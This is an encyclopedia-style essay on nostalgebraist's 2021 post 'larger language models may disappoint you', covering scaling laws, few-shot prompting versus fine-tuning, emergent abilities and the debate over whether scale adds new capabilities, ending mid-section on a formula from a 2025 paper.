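# nostalgebraist's "larger language models may disappoint you" and the case against extrapolating from scaling

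## The essay and the argument it answers

The essay *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, is about what happens as language models get larger. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. In 2020 OpenAI had released GPT-3, by far the largest such model at the time. Some observers, whom nostalgebraist called enthusiasts, concluded that even larger models might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. In the essay, nostalgebraist agrees that larger models will predict text better and better, but denies that anyone had shown the models to be getting smarter at a rate that mattered.

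nostalgebraist knew the models mainly from using them. For several years nostalgebraist ran a bot on the blogging site tumblr, nicknamed Frank, which wrote posts with a GPT model that nostalgebraist had trained further on the blog's own archive and later on other tumblr text. The underlying model grew from 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to 1.5 billion, then to 2.7 and 6.1 billion with models from EleutherAI, a group that builds openly available language models. By nostalgebraist's later account, the bot ended on a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama. It had written some 80,000 posts by the time of the essay, and for a long stretch nostalgebraist read every one. Language models are also a regular subject of nostalgebraist's posts on LessWrong, the discussion forum where the essay appeared; a 2020 post, "GPT-3: a disappointing paper", had already criticised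 OpenAI's presentation of its results.

nostalgebraist wrote the draft in July 2021 and published it on 26 November, with a warning that it would probably never be finished and that some of its claims no longer had the author's full support. Dated notes in the text take back particular passages. In one, nostalgebraist admits having written about the smoothness of progress in ignorance of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests whose early results included some sudden jumps. The last three sections consist only of notes on what they would have covered. Two of them were meant to review the evidence that GPT-3 was smarter than its predecessor GPT-2, and this is a serious gap, because the whole dispute turns on that evidence. What remains is a critique of how people tested the models, together with a good deal of personal experience.

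### Loss, scaling laws and the GPT models

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text. With base-2 logarithms, loss is measured in bits, so a model that gave the actual next token a probability of one half would lose one bit on it. Lower loss is better, but no model can reach zero, because writers are never fully predictable. The lowest possible loss is the text's entropy, the unpredictability that remains after a reader has used every pattern in it.

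Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found that loss falls along a regular curve as developers add parameters, training data or computing power, provided that none of the other ingredients is the bottleneck. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines such a scaling law with a floor term. In symbols:

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

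Here C is the amount of compute (or data, or parameters), L∞ is the floor, A is a constant, and α determines how quickly the loss approaches the floor. For language models α is small. The curve that OpenAI fitted to its GPT-3 models has no floor term and an exponent of 0.048, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 10%, and halving the loss would take roughly two million times the compute. This regularity has been observed only over the range that researchers have measured, so *From Approximation to Emergence* treats it as a local empirical model. It also applies only to loss, which is measured separately from performance on downstream tasks such as translation or arithmetic.

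GPT-2 came in several sizes, from 124 million parameters to 1.5 billion. GPT-3 has 175 billion. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained it alongside seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters, to see whether loss and downstream scores both improve smoothly with size.

Until GPT-3, researchers had mostly fine-tuned a language model before testing it on a task, which means training the finished model further on examples of that task, typically thousands of them. Brown and colleagues left GPT-3 unchanged and used few-shot prompting, in which the input contains some solved examples, usually between 10 and 100, followed by an unsolved one for the model to complete. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples and 71.2% with several. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, few-shot scores rose faster with model size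 than scores without examples did.

### The enthusiasts' case

nostalgebraist reconstructs the enthusiasts' argument in four steps:

1. Loss will keep falling. More compute and data are enough, no new ideas are needed, and so somebody will do it.
2. The fall could continue all the way down to the entropy of text.
3. A model that predicted text that well would need a large share of all human abilities.
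4. Feasible reductions in loss make models smarter fast enough to matter.

nostalgebraist credits roughly this argument to two writers, the essayist gwern and Leo Gao, who went by bmk. Both had published their versions in 2020, within months of GPT-3.

Gwern's evidence that loss would keep falling was GPT-3. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), gwern admitted expecting returns to flatten at around 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 went well past that size and its loss stayed on the same trend. Gwern also didn't see money as an obstacle, since GPT-3 had cost perhaps five million dollars to train and a model a hundred times larger would, by gwern's estimate, cost at most about a hundredth as much as the Manhattan Project. In *Building AGI Using Language Models* (2020), Gao thought the loss might keep falling "possibly right up until it hits the Shannon entropy of text", without any clever new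 architecture.

To explain why better prediction should amount to intelligence, gwern followed a model through its training. Guessing uniformly at random gives a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning which letters are common brings that down to about 5, and learning which words exist brings it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the sentences begin to make sense. After that, the gains become tiny. Always picking the right pronoun for a woman called Janelle, instead of guessing between "he" and "she", improves the average by less than 0.02 bits per character. Keeping track of whether a character in a story is alive or dead improves it by far less. Humans achieve about 0.7 bits per character, and gwern argued that the remaining gap must consist of what models still get wrong, including causality, common sense and other people's motives.

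Gao described the same progression as a series of halvings. Stringing words together by simple statistics covers half the distance to perfect prediction, then grammar, staying on topic, and logical consistency in turn each cover half of what remains. Gao reasoned that once a model has learned the easy patterns, it can only improve by modelling the world that the text describes.

None of this gives a timetable, as gwern acknowledged. The argument from prediction to intelligence had "never struck me as convincing", gwern wrote, because computer science has plenty of procedures that would produce intelligence given impossible resources. Learning the subtler patterns might require more text than exists, or models might have to grow by 100 orders of magnitude (a factor of 10^100).

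GPT-3 changed gwern's mind because it could translate, do some arithmetic and unscramble anagrams from examples in its input, without fine-tuning. Gwern took this as a sign that the model had learned how to learn. In gwern's view, GPT-2 had shown nothing comparable, though it was trained in much the same way at less than a hundredth of the size. So an actual jump in scale had produced a jump in ability, and there was no obvious reason for the next one to produce nothing. Gwern relied partly on reading GPT-3's poems and jokes, since by gwern's account the standard benchmarks had largely failed to capture the improvement.

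gwern also tried to put numbers on it. GPT-2's loss was about 3.3 and GPT-3's about 1.73, a fall of nearly half, and up to a thousand times more compute would bring it to about 1.24. The first comparison mixes units, however. The figure for GPT-2 is in bits, while OpenAI's formula, which produced the other two, uses natural logarithms. On that scale GPT-2 stands at about 2.3, and the fall to GPT-3 was only about a quarter. If anything the correction helps gwern. The next drop, of just under 30%, would then be about as large as the one that had separated GPT-2 from GPT-3.

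gwern wrote "I don't know" about what that drop would bring, and nobody else knew either, as far as gwern could tell. Gao thought the assumption "most likely to be wrong" was that larger models would understand the world better, and wrote that nobody knows how close to the entropy of text a model must come. Gao expected an answer only once models with one, ten and a hundred trillion parameters existed. In a later discussion, *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, gwern added that scores on downstream tasks are "wildly jumpy" even where the loss curve is smooth, and suggested that the smooth curve is an average over hundreds or thousands of separate breakthroughs. gwern therefore considered a smooth loss curve poor grounds for expecting smooth progress. The jumps also make it hard to predict which abilities the next model will have, so gwern and Gao, the two writers whom nostalgebraist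 names, were less certain about the fourth step than the list suggests.

### Where nostalgebraist disagrees

nostalgebraist accepts the first three steps and disputes only the fourth. Suppose that enough scaling really would turn a language model into an AGI. Nothing follows about when. If one more factor of ten makes a model noticeably smarter, the forecasts of falling loss are important news. If it takes a hundred factors of ten, they have no practical meaning. That second figure is the one gwern had used for the doubts that GPT-3 dispelled.

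nostalgebraist's other version of the worry concerns where on the loss curve the valuable abilities lie. Most of what people mean by general intelligence might sit in the very last sliver of loss above the entropy of text, in a difference so small that ordinary test sets could not tell it from sampling noise. Loss could then fall on schedule for decades while the abilities that matter stayed out of reach. This is uncomfortably close to gwern's own picture. If the last bits are the deepest, a model has to get through all the shallow ones first, and each further gain costs more than the one before.

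One of the unwritten sections would have explained why things might turn out this way, drawing on a 2020 paper by Sharma and Kaplan. They treat data as points on a surface and link how quickly models improve with scale to the number of dimensions the surface has. They suggested that the surface might be shaped like a pancake, broad in some dimensions and very thin in others. A model would learn the broad dimensions first, and progress could slow once only the thin ones were left. nostalgebraist added that high-level abilities might be stored in the thin ones. This is only a conjecture, but it describes how a scaling law could hold over a long range and then stop producing gains when the high-level abilities are what remains to be learned.

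The enthusiasts replied that the leap from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had already happened. nostalgebraist therefore treats that leap as the premise the argument depends on. If GPT-3 is meaningfully smarter than GPT-2, the case for concern is complete. Otherwise, the case is unproven until better evidence arrives, though far from refuted. The blogger janus, who sided with the enthusiasts, agreed in the comments that this was the crux.

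nostalgebraist's own position lay between two camps. On one side were people who feared that the first superhuman AI might be a scaled-up GPT. On the other were people who saw a sudden leap in what machines could do and shrugged. The shrugging was real enough: gwern, looking back in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), recalled that the GPT-3 paper had met with "much scoffing". nostalgebraist thought the new models a huge advance over earlier language software, but held that most of the advance was already present in the smallest of them. Future models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate the routine language work that one could almost imagine giving to GPT-3, and people would make wonderful things with them. They might one day serve as components of an AGI.

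The essay makes a cautious claim and a much bolder one. The cautious claim is that GPT-3's results did not justify confident extrapolation from falling loss to rising intelligence. This is a claim about the evidence, and it implies only that better testing is needed. The bold claim is a forecast that larger models would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not, "or indeed, really in any way that GPT-2 was not". They would produce text that sounded more like abstract reasoning, and "little will come of it". Doubts about the tests are not enough to establish this forecast, which also needs an account of what scale does. Nostalgebraist's account was that scale makes existing abilities more reliable without adding fundamentally new ones. Nostalgebraist does not withdraw the forecast in any of the notes from November 2021, though the general disclaimer at the top may cover it.

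A far more capable successor to GPT-3 would disprove the bold claim, but it would not settle whether anyone in 2021 had good reason to be sure such a model was coming.

LessWrong's moderators added the essay to their curated list, and the curator called it perhaps the best thing they had read about GPT-3. In the forum's review of its 2021 posts, 238 people voted, and the essay came 33rd of the 149 posts ranked in *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* (2023). It also received an honourable mention and $100, according to *Prizes for the 2021 Review* (2023).

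## Whether few-shot scores showed that GPT-3 was smarter

The enthusiasts' evidence that GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2 came largely from prompting GPT-3 and judging what it wrote. nostalgebraist thought this was a very poor way to find out what a model can do, and suspected that the enthusiasts had no idea how poor it was.

### What a prompt measures

To find out whether a mouse can solve a maze, an experimenter puts food at the end. The mouse wants the food, so if it can find the way, it probably will. nostalgebraist called such tests ecological evaluation. For a language model, the equivalent of food is further training. Researchers can fine-tune the model on the task, or build it into an agent that must understand text to earn a reward. Either way, training strengthens whatever helps with the task, including any useful ability the model already has.

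Prompting offers no such reward. Training has made GPT-3 good at predicting how a text continues, and many of the people who wrote its training texts were ignorant, careless or strange. To predict a weak student's homework, a model has to make the mistakes that student would make. nostalgebraist therefore expected prompted performance to fall well short of what any language model can do.

Comparing models of different sizes introduces another error. To do well on a prompt, a model must guess which task the writer had in mind and then perform it. Larger models are better at both, so part of the rise in scores with size may come from better guessing, but people tend to credit all of it to better performance of the task. Few-shot scores can therefore underestimate every model's ability and still overestimate how much scale improves it.

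Small changes in wording can affect scores too. *GPT Understands, Too* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) tested BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks, on where things are located. Adding the word "In" before the blank raised its accuracy from 31% to 51%. An experimenter can try many wordings and keep the best one, but nostalgebraist objected that the score then measures a person and a machine together, and that hardly anyone works as hard on prompts for the smallest GPT-2 as on prompts for GPT-3.

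One commenter on the essay defended few-shot prompts because they take no cleverness to write, whereas a carefully tailored prompt may contain part of the answer. In the commenter's deliberately absurd example, a prompt that gets GPT-3 to prove a famous conjecture is worthless if it contains the proof. The solved examples in few-shot prompts also give all tasks the same plain format, which makes scores easier to compare. The commenter wanted to know both whether a model can do something and how much help it needs from the prompt. That is a good reason to keep reporting few-shot scores, though it also implies that they combine the model's ability with its need for help.

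### GPT-3 against a model 500 times smaller

nostalgebraist's first case study compares GPT-3 with BERT-Large, which has 335 million parameters. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, Brown and colleagues reported an average of 71.8 for GPT-3 with few-shot prompts and 69.0 for a fine-tuned BERT-Large. If a model 500 times smaller could do this, the scores were hardly proof of a new kind of intelligence.

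The complaint dates from May 2020, when nostalgebraist responded to the GPT-3 paper with "GPT-3: a disappointing paper". nostalgebraist accused OpenAI of running an enormous model on standard benchmarks, and doing only fairly well on them, while barely examining what the model learned from its examples. In a later review of the post, nostalgebraist summarized the paper's message as "Our 175B model can do as well as BERT", and called this an inadvertent argument against prompting. nostalgebraist had originally called the paper about the least interesting one imaginable on its subject, but conceded in the review that it was worth knowing what happens at such a size, even if the answer is nothing much. nostalgebraist had also assumed that nobody would use few-shot prompting in practice, and was surprised when OpenAI decided to sell access to GPT-3 on that basis.

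GPT-3 matched BERT-Large on average but not on most of the tasks. In Brown and colleagues' results, GPT-3 scored 92% to BERT-Large's 71% on a test of causal reasoning and 90% to 71% on one of the reading tests. It lost by 49% to 70% on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The two models roughly matched on only three of the eight tasks. BERT-Large was also fine-tuned on far more examples, 125,000 in all, while GPT-3's prompts contained 32 per task. nostalgebraist replied that some of the tasks have only a few hundred training examples, and that BERT can work with 10 to 100 if researchers try hard enough.

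WiC best illustrates the essay's point. GPT-3 scored 49% on it, no better than chance. nostalgebraist blamed a careless prompt, but this was unfair because Brown and colleagues had tried several phrasings and none worked. Liu and colleagues, however, fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters and got 70% on the same task. GPT-3 could very likely have done at least as well if it had been fine-tuned too.

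If few-shot scores are unreliable, they also can't support the essay's bolder claim by showing that GPT-3 is no smarter than GPT-2. nostalgebraist recognized that either GPT-3 was far more able than its scores suggested, or hundreds of times more parameters had added almost nothing, which would have been a dramatic failure of scaling. nostalgebraist wrote that "no one knows" which is true, and that no amount of prompting could show which.

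### What further training revealed

In November 2021 nostalgebraist added a note saying that "No one knows" had been wrong. Liu and colleagues had already published a suitable test that March. A language model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers. Their method, P-tuning, replaces some of the words in a prompt with lists of numbers that match no word, and training adjusts these lists until the model does the task well. On seven SuperGLUE tasks, a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 averaged 75.6 with P-tuning, and BERT-Large averaged 74.6. For SuperGLUE, Liu and colleagues also trained the model's own parameters. Fine-tuning GPT-2 with an ordinary written prompt already got it to 74.9, so P-tuning's special prompts added only 0.7 points.

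The result still means that GPT-3's scores can't be excused by how much context GPT models use. They use only the text before the word they are predicting, whereas BERT uses the text on both sides of a blank. nostalgebraist had once guessed that a GPT model might need to be about 100 times larger than a BERT model to compete with it, but with the right training, it could compete at the same size.

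nostalgebraist's note went on to say that no such results for a model as large as GPT-3 had come to the author's attention. In fact they had been available since June 2021, a month before the draft. *LoRA* (2021), a paper on a cheap way to fine-tune large models, includes tests of GPT-3 itself. On MNLI, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, GPT-3 scored 40.6% with few-shot prompts and 89.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. A method close to P-tuning, which left GPT-3's own parameters alone, reached 88.6%. The few-shot score had been only seven points above chance.

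Together these papers allow a rough version of the comparison nostalgebraist wanted. RTE is a simpler test of whether one sentence implies another. Brown and colleagues found that, with prompts, only the largest GPT-3 did convincingly better than chance, at 69%. The ability therefore seemed to appear somewhere above 13 billion parameters, the size of the next largest version. After training, however, Liu and colleagues' small GPT-2 scored 75.5%, and GPT-3 scored 85.4% in *LoRA*. So a model 500 times smaller than GPT-3 could learn most of the ability. GPT-3 still made about 40% fewer mistakes, and this gain is much harder to attribute to better guessing of the task, though the exact gap means little because the training methods differed.

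Another experiment by Liu and colleagues had the opposite result. They tested how many facts models could recall, such as the city where Dante was born, first with handwritten prompts and then with P-tuning. This time they kept the models' own parameters fixed.

| Model | Parameters | Facts recalled, handwritten prompts | Facts recalled, P-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 20.3% | 46.5% |
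| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 22.8% | 54.4% |
| MegatronLM | 11 billion | 23.1% | 64.2% |

Scale seems to add almost nothing with handwritten prompts, but the largest model recalls nearly 18 percentage points more than the smallest when both use P-tuning. The handwritten prompts hid a gain from scale, although nostalgebraist had expected prompts to exaggerate such gains. Some of the improvement may come from learning which answers are common, because the training facts resembled the test facts. But the experiment makes it hard to assume that prompting always biases results in the same direction.

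### Whether training can be trusted to find an ability

In the comments, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger questioned the essay's preferred method, arguing that a model might well have an ability that fine-tuning or reinforcement learning fails to reach. nostalgebraist conceded that such tests only set a lower limit on a model's abilities, but said this is true of every test. A student can fail a maths exam despite knowing the material, but will almost never pass by luck without knowing it. nostalgebraist thought training differs from other tests because it pushes the model to use any ability that would improve its results.

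How capable GPT-3 appears after training depends on how much data it is trained on. *LoRA* reports GPT-3's scores on MNLI after training on the same 100 examples with four different methods. The method closest to P-tuning reached 37.6%, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing. A related method reached 48.3%, ordinary fine-tuning 60.2% and LoRA 63.8%. With all 392,000 examples, the four methods scored between 88.6% and 91.7%. Hubinger's worry was therefore justified for small training sets, and the weakest method was the kind that nostalgebraist's correction relied on. A researcher who tried only that method with 100 examples might have concluded that GPT-3 could hardly do the task.

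Large training sets raise a different problem, because they may teach the model something it could not do before. nostalgebraist doubted that this matters much, since researchers had obtained the benefits of full fine-tuning by adjusting only a network's bias terms, a small group of parameters that make existing patterns count for more or less. *LoRA* offers some support, since its method reached 91.7% on MNLI by training 4.7 million added parameters, fewer than one for every 30,000 in GPT-3. The paper suggests that these changes amplify features the model had learned but not emphasised. However, neither result rules out new learning, because even a small change can teach a model something.

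### What the solved examples do

The essay's other case study is about why solved examples help. Brown and colleagues described the benefit, which grew with model size, as meta-learning. They noted in a footnote that the term leaves open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or only recognises one from its training. nostalgebraist thought casual readers would assume the first, more exciting meaning. That meaning made little sense for translation, because nobody learns French from 100 pairs of sentences, so a model that can translate after reading them must have known French already.

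janus had investigated this in a blog post, "Language models are 0-shot interpreters", by repeating OpenAI's French-to-English test and looking at the individual failures. Without examples, GPT-3 often made no attempt to translate. It produced a blank line, or more French. The standard score for translations averages over a whole test set, so good translations mixed with blanks can score the same as translations that are all mediocre. As nostalgebraist summarises the experiment, GPT-3 seemed to translate about as accurately without examples as with them, provided that it tried. Once a prompt had made the task clear, further examples added nothing. A single example could even do harm, because GPT-3 sometimes took its content to be relevant to the next sentence.

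The blog post built on an argument by Reynolds and McDonell (2021) in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* that examples often help a model locate a task it has already learned. Later experiments on GPT-3's translations fit this account. Corrupting the original sentences in the examples had surprisingly little effect, but corrupting their translations could make the output much worse, apparently because the model needed examples of the kind of text to produce.

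Min and colleagues ran a more general test in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022). In prompts for classification and multiple-choice tasks, they replaced the correct answers in the examples with random ones, and scores barely fell. Scores did depend on whether the examples showed the possible answers, the kind of text to expect and the overall format. If the models had been learning the task from the examples, wrong answers should have lowered scores substantially.

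janus nevertheless believed that GPT-3 could learn from its input, and said so in the comments on the essay. A model that continues a long story has to pick up what the characters are like and what has happened to them, and a list of solved examples is just a special case of this. But janus also described a test in which learning explained very little. GPT-3 sorted lists of five whole numbers correctly 28% of the time when the prompt described the task in ordinary English, 50% with ten solved examples, and 76% with no examples but a prompt written like Python documentation. The best prompt contained no extra information about how to sort. This pattern does not hold for every model, though. The later davinci-002, given lists of ten numbers, managed about 60% with either the plain or the Python-style prompt and only about 25% with 32 examples.

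Some of Brown and colleagues' own results are harder to explain as recognition. They inserted random punctuation between the letters of a word and asked GPT-3 for the original. It succeeded 8% of the time with only an instruction and 67% with 100 examples. Such puzzles were probably uncommon in its training text, and they concluded that the model did seem to learn the task from the prompt. A sceptic could answer that the examples only clarified an unclear instruction.

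That answer does not easily explain GPT-3's arithmetic scores. In a 2020 post, nostalgebraist asked what a model could get from the fiftieth solved sum that it had not got from the first 49. On three-digit addition, GPT-3 scored 34% with no examples, 66% with one and 80% with the full set. One example should be enough to show that the task is addition, yet the others added about 15 points. Perhaps fifty correct sums also suggest that the writer is careful, so a model imitating the writer should make fewer mistakes. That would be the essay's own explanation of why prompts understate ability, and it would not require the model to learn any arithmetic from the examples.

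Stronger evidence of learning came in 2023, when Jerry Wei and colleagues published "Larger language models do in-context learning differently". They reversed the answers in the examples, so that a favourable film review carried the label "negative". Small models mostly ignored the reversal and labelled new reviews in the usual way, but large models could follow it. They had to take the reversed rule from the prompt, because it contradicted their training. OpenAI's talk of meta-learning was therefore better founded than the essay allowed, at least for large models, even though the translation scores were weak evidence for it.

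### Prompted and trained scores across scale

The essay's most important complaint was that nobody had compared models of different sizes by training them on the tasks. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, did something close to this. They studied tasks on which few-shot scores stay near chance in weaker models and then begin to climb, including GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They used OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, saved at many points during training, and ranked them by loss instead of size. They described each curve with a simple formula:

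Score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's loss, B is roughly the score from guessing, E is the loss below which the score starts to climb, and A is how steeply it climbs. Fine-tuning raised E, so scores began to climb in weaker models. More fine-tuning data raised it further. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed similarly.

So a model that looks incapable when prompted may be quite close to doing the task, as nostalgebraist had argued. But the trained models' curves also have a flat part, where models below a certain level scored near the bottom even after fine-tuning on all the available data. This counts against a stronger reading of the essay, in which even very small models have the ability and only need the right incentive to show it.

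Snell and colleagues then used this pattern to make forecasts. They fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data, fitted a curve to the changes in E, and extended it back to the handful of examples in a few-shot prompt. On four benchmarks, this predicted to within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms) where few-shot scores would begin to climb. In the best cases, the method worked for models trained with up to four times as much compute as those they had used. GPT-3 has more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, so even a method built for forecasting covers far less than the jump the two sides were arguing about.

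## Whether scale adds new abilities or improves old ones

Better tests could measure how much smarter GPT-3 is than GPT-2, but they would not explain what scale does to a model. The essay's bold claim depends on the view that scale mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, an effect nostalgebraist called "de-noising".

Nostalgebraist's evidence came partly from running the tumblr bot and partly from an argument about how training works. Each move to a larger model made a barely noticeable difference to the bot, and none added a skill that nostalgebraist could name. With 6.1 billion parameters, the bot just stayed coherent for longer than it had with 774 million.

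### The argument from the training loss

A model's loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual next token. This curve is much steeper near p = 0 than near p = 1, so the same increase in p reduces the loss far more where the model predicts badly.

| Change in p | Loss before (bits) | Loss after (bits) | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 6.64 | 5.64 | 1.00 |
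| 50% to 51% | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 98% to 99% | 0.029 | 0.014 | 0.015 |

This curve is convex, so uneven performance raises the average loss. If a model gives the right token a probability of 50% in two kinds of text, its loss is 1 bit per token on both. A model that gives it 90% in one kind and 10% in the other has the same average probability, but its average loss is 1.74 bits per token.

nostalgebraist concluded that training puts extra capacity into whatever a model does worst. The training text includes physics preprints, clickbait and badly scanned old law books, and a model should become passable at all of it before it excels at any of it. Every skill should therefore show up in weak form in a fairly small model and then climb slowly, with the model seeming to understand 10% of the time, then 11%. Children seem to develop differently. They fail to understand something at one age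 and grasp it fully a year or two later, and nostalgebraist thought this leads people to expect similar stages in language models.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Weak spots have priority only if extra capacity adds a fixed number of percentage points to p. Doubling p reduces the loss by one bit, whether it goes from 1% to 2% or from 50% to 100%, so if capacity tends to multiply probabilities, weak spots lose their advantage. Frequency matters too, because training minimises the average loss over all the text. Improving one token in a million by one bit lowers that average less than improving one token in a hundred by a thousandth of a bit. Some skills may also need a lot of capacity before they bring any gain, and some bad predictions can't improve, such as the next digit of a stranger's phone number.

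nostalgebraist partly allowed for this, writing that a model becomes passable at each thing at the smallest scale it can manage, given the competition from everything else. But for a skill that is both rare and hard, that scale could be enormous.

### How sudden steps can add up to a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, worked out what happens if skills don't improve gradually at all. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate units, which they call quanta, and that the model has either learned a given unit or not. It learns the most frequently useful ones first. The k-th unit helps with a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(α+1)), so each is rarer than the one before. On the tokens that need it, learning a unit lowers the loss from b to a. Adding up the loss from everything still unlearned after n units gives approximately:

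L(n) = a + K · (b − a) · n^(−α)

Here K is a constant. If every unit takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, and the formula becomes a scaling law with a floor at a. The total falls smoothly even though the model learns each skill in one step, because there are many steps, each small compared with the total.

Michaud and colleagues then built an artificial dataset with this structure. It has 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. In each one, a network gets a string of 100 bits and has to output whether the sum of three particular bits is odd or even. Knowing two of the three bits doesn't help predict the answer, so a network that uses only two does no better than guessing. As the networks grew or had more data, their overall loss followed a power law. But each subtask had a rough scale below which the networks failed and above which they succeeded,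 and they learned the common subtasks first.

Michaud and colleagues trained these networks with the same kind of convex loss that language models use, so the experiment is a direct counterexample to the idea that convex loss makes every skill rise gradually. To see whether language is anything like these puzzles, they tracked the loss on individual tokens across a family of EleutherAI models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters. On some tokens the loss dropped abruptly at one model size. More typically it improved at several sizes, which is closer to what nostalgebraist described.

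Michaud and colleagues suggest that tokens whose loss falls gradually depend on many units at once. They also admit that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation, and that some of the abrupt drops could be noise, since they had only one training run at each size. Another of their results fits nostalgebraist's picture of levelling less well. By far the most common loss on a token was close to zero, and the share of such tokens grew with model size, but most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits. Models evidently predict many tokens almost perfectly while predicting others very badly, though some of those may be tokens that nobody could predict.

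### Presidents and BIG-Bench

OpenAI researchers had described what looked like learning in stages. When asked about American presidents, models with 100 million parameters always answered George Washington, and only models with about 3 billion could tell the first president from the second. nostalgebraist had seen smaller models get facts right that were much more obscure, and doubted that a model needed 3 billion parameters to tell the two presidents apart.

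nostalgebraist replaced the questions with a list of presidents and their dates in office, running from Washington to Trump. At each new entry, nostalgebraist recorded the probability that the GPT-2 models, and four models from OpenAI's paid service, gave to the first token of the correct name. nostalgebraist also recorded where that token ranked among each model's guesses. The smaller GPT-2 models were often unsure and gave every name a low probability, but the right one was frequently among their top ten. A test that counts only the first guess would miss this knowledge, and so could make a gradual improvement look like a sudden one.

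The experiment is weaker evidence that small models understand the order of the presidents, because lists like this are common on the web and a model might continue one from memory without being able to identify the second president. nostalgebraist warned that the results probably depended on the prompt, and never finished the section.

When drafting the essay, nostalgebraist knew of only one ability that seemed to appear suddenly, GPT-3's arithmetic. The note added in November 2021 gave more examples, from early results that the BIG-Bench project had presented in a livestream that May. Scores rose smoothly on two of the tasks shown and jumped at around 100 billion parameters on two others. The average score over all tasks also began to rise faster at about that size, though nostalgebraist pointed out that this depends on which tasks are included.

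Srivastava and colleagues published the full BIG-Bench results in 2022, covering more than 200 tasks. Scores tended to rise steadily on tasks that mostly required knowledge. Sudden breakthroughs were more common on tasks that had several steps or gave no credit for near misses. A commenter later told nostalgebraist that Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, seemed to have jumped on about a quarter of the tasks. In the essay, nostalgebraist had treated sudden jumps as very hard to find, but that view was no longer tenable for scores as usually measured.

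### Whether the scoring creates the jumps

Jason Wei and colleagues named these jumps in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. A year later, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" that most of the jumps came from the choice of metric.

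Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and only a fully correct answer gets credit. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% to 90%, its score rises from 3% to 59%, with most of the increase in the second half of the rise. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, and the improvement became much smoother. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities in BIG-Bench appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit.

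A reply in the comments on the essay made this point more generally. If people define an ability as something a model either has or lacks, models must start to have it at some size. But performance improves gradually, from chance to 1% better than chance, then 2%, so the switch is "almost always an artifact of the map". The advice to use finer measures has lasted. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that accuracy can jump between model sizes while the average probability of the correct choice improves more predictably.

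Changing the metric doesn't remove every jump, however. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites work in which some breakthroughs remained "stubbornly emergent". Snell and colleagues' fine-tuned models also had a flat stretch before their scores began to rise. Even a perfectly smooth curve would not show that small models already have the ability, since a model that gets half the digits of a sum right still can't add. Schaeffer's argument supports nostalgebraist's claim that progress is gradual, but gives much less support to the claim that scale adds no new abilities.

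### Small improvements on long tasks

janus expected jumps even if models improved smoothly at every individual step. Many tasks are a chain of steps that must all go right. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a task of 100 steps succeeds with probability p^100. janus worked this out for three levels of accuracy, shown here with the length of task at which the chance of success drops below one half.

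| Accuracy per step | Success on 100 steps | Steps at which success drops below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

A model at the first level is useless for the 100-step task, but a model at the last level could do it routinely. janus added that a GPT model treats its own mistakes as part of the text it has to continue, so one error tends to lead to others. janus and collaborators had found in experiments that larger models were dramatically better at maths problems broken into several steps, while accuracy on problems answered in one step rose more continuously.

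nostalgebraist had not thought of this argument and took it seriously. Writing ordinary text is also a long chain of steps, nostalgebraist replied, yet its quality improves smoothly. One reason is that an odd choice of word seldom ruins a text. Another is that even small models pick an acceptable token almost every time. janus's effect therefore matters only while scaling carries a model's accuracy across a range like the one in the table. But nostalgebraist also accepted that every multi-step task must cross that range at some scale, and thought this might explain GPT-3's arithmetic. A network may work out a sum in stages, one layer after another, with some chance of error at each.

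This concession is consistent with the account of de-noising, since scale only has to make each step more reliable, but it undermines the conclusion that little would come of de-noising. If fewer errors per step can turn a hopeless task into a routine one, then de-noising is a way for models to gain abilities. Whether to call those abilities fundamentally new is, as janus said, a matter of definition.

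Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the same arithmetic into a formula for the longest task a model can complete with a given chance of success s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

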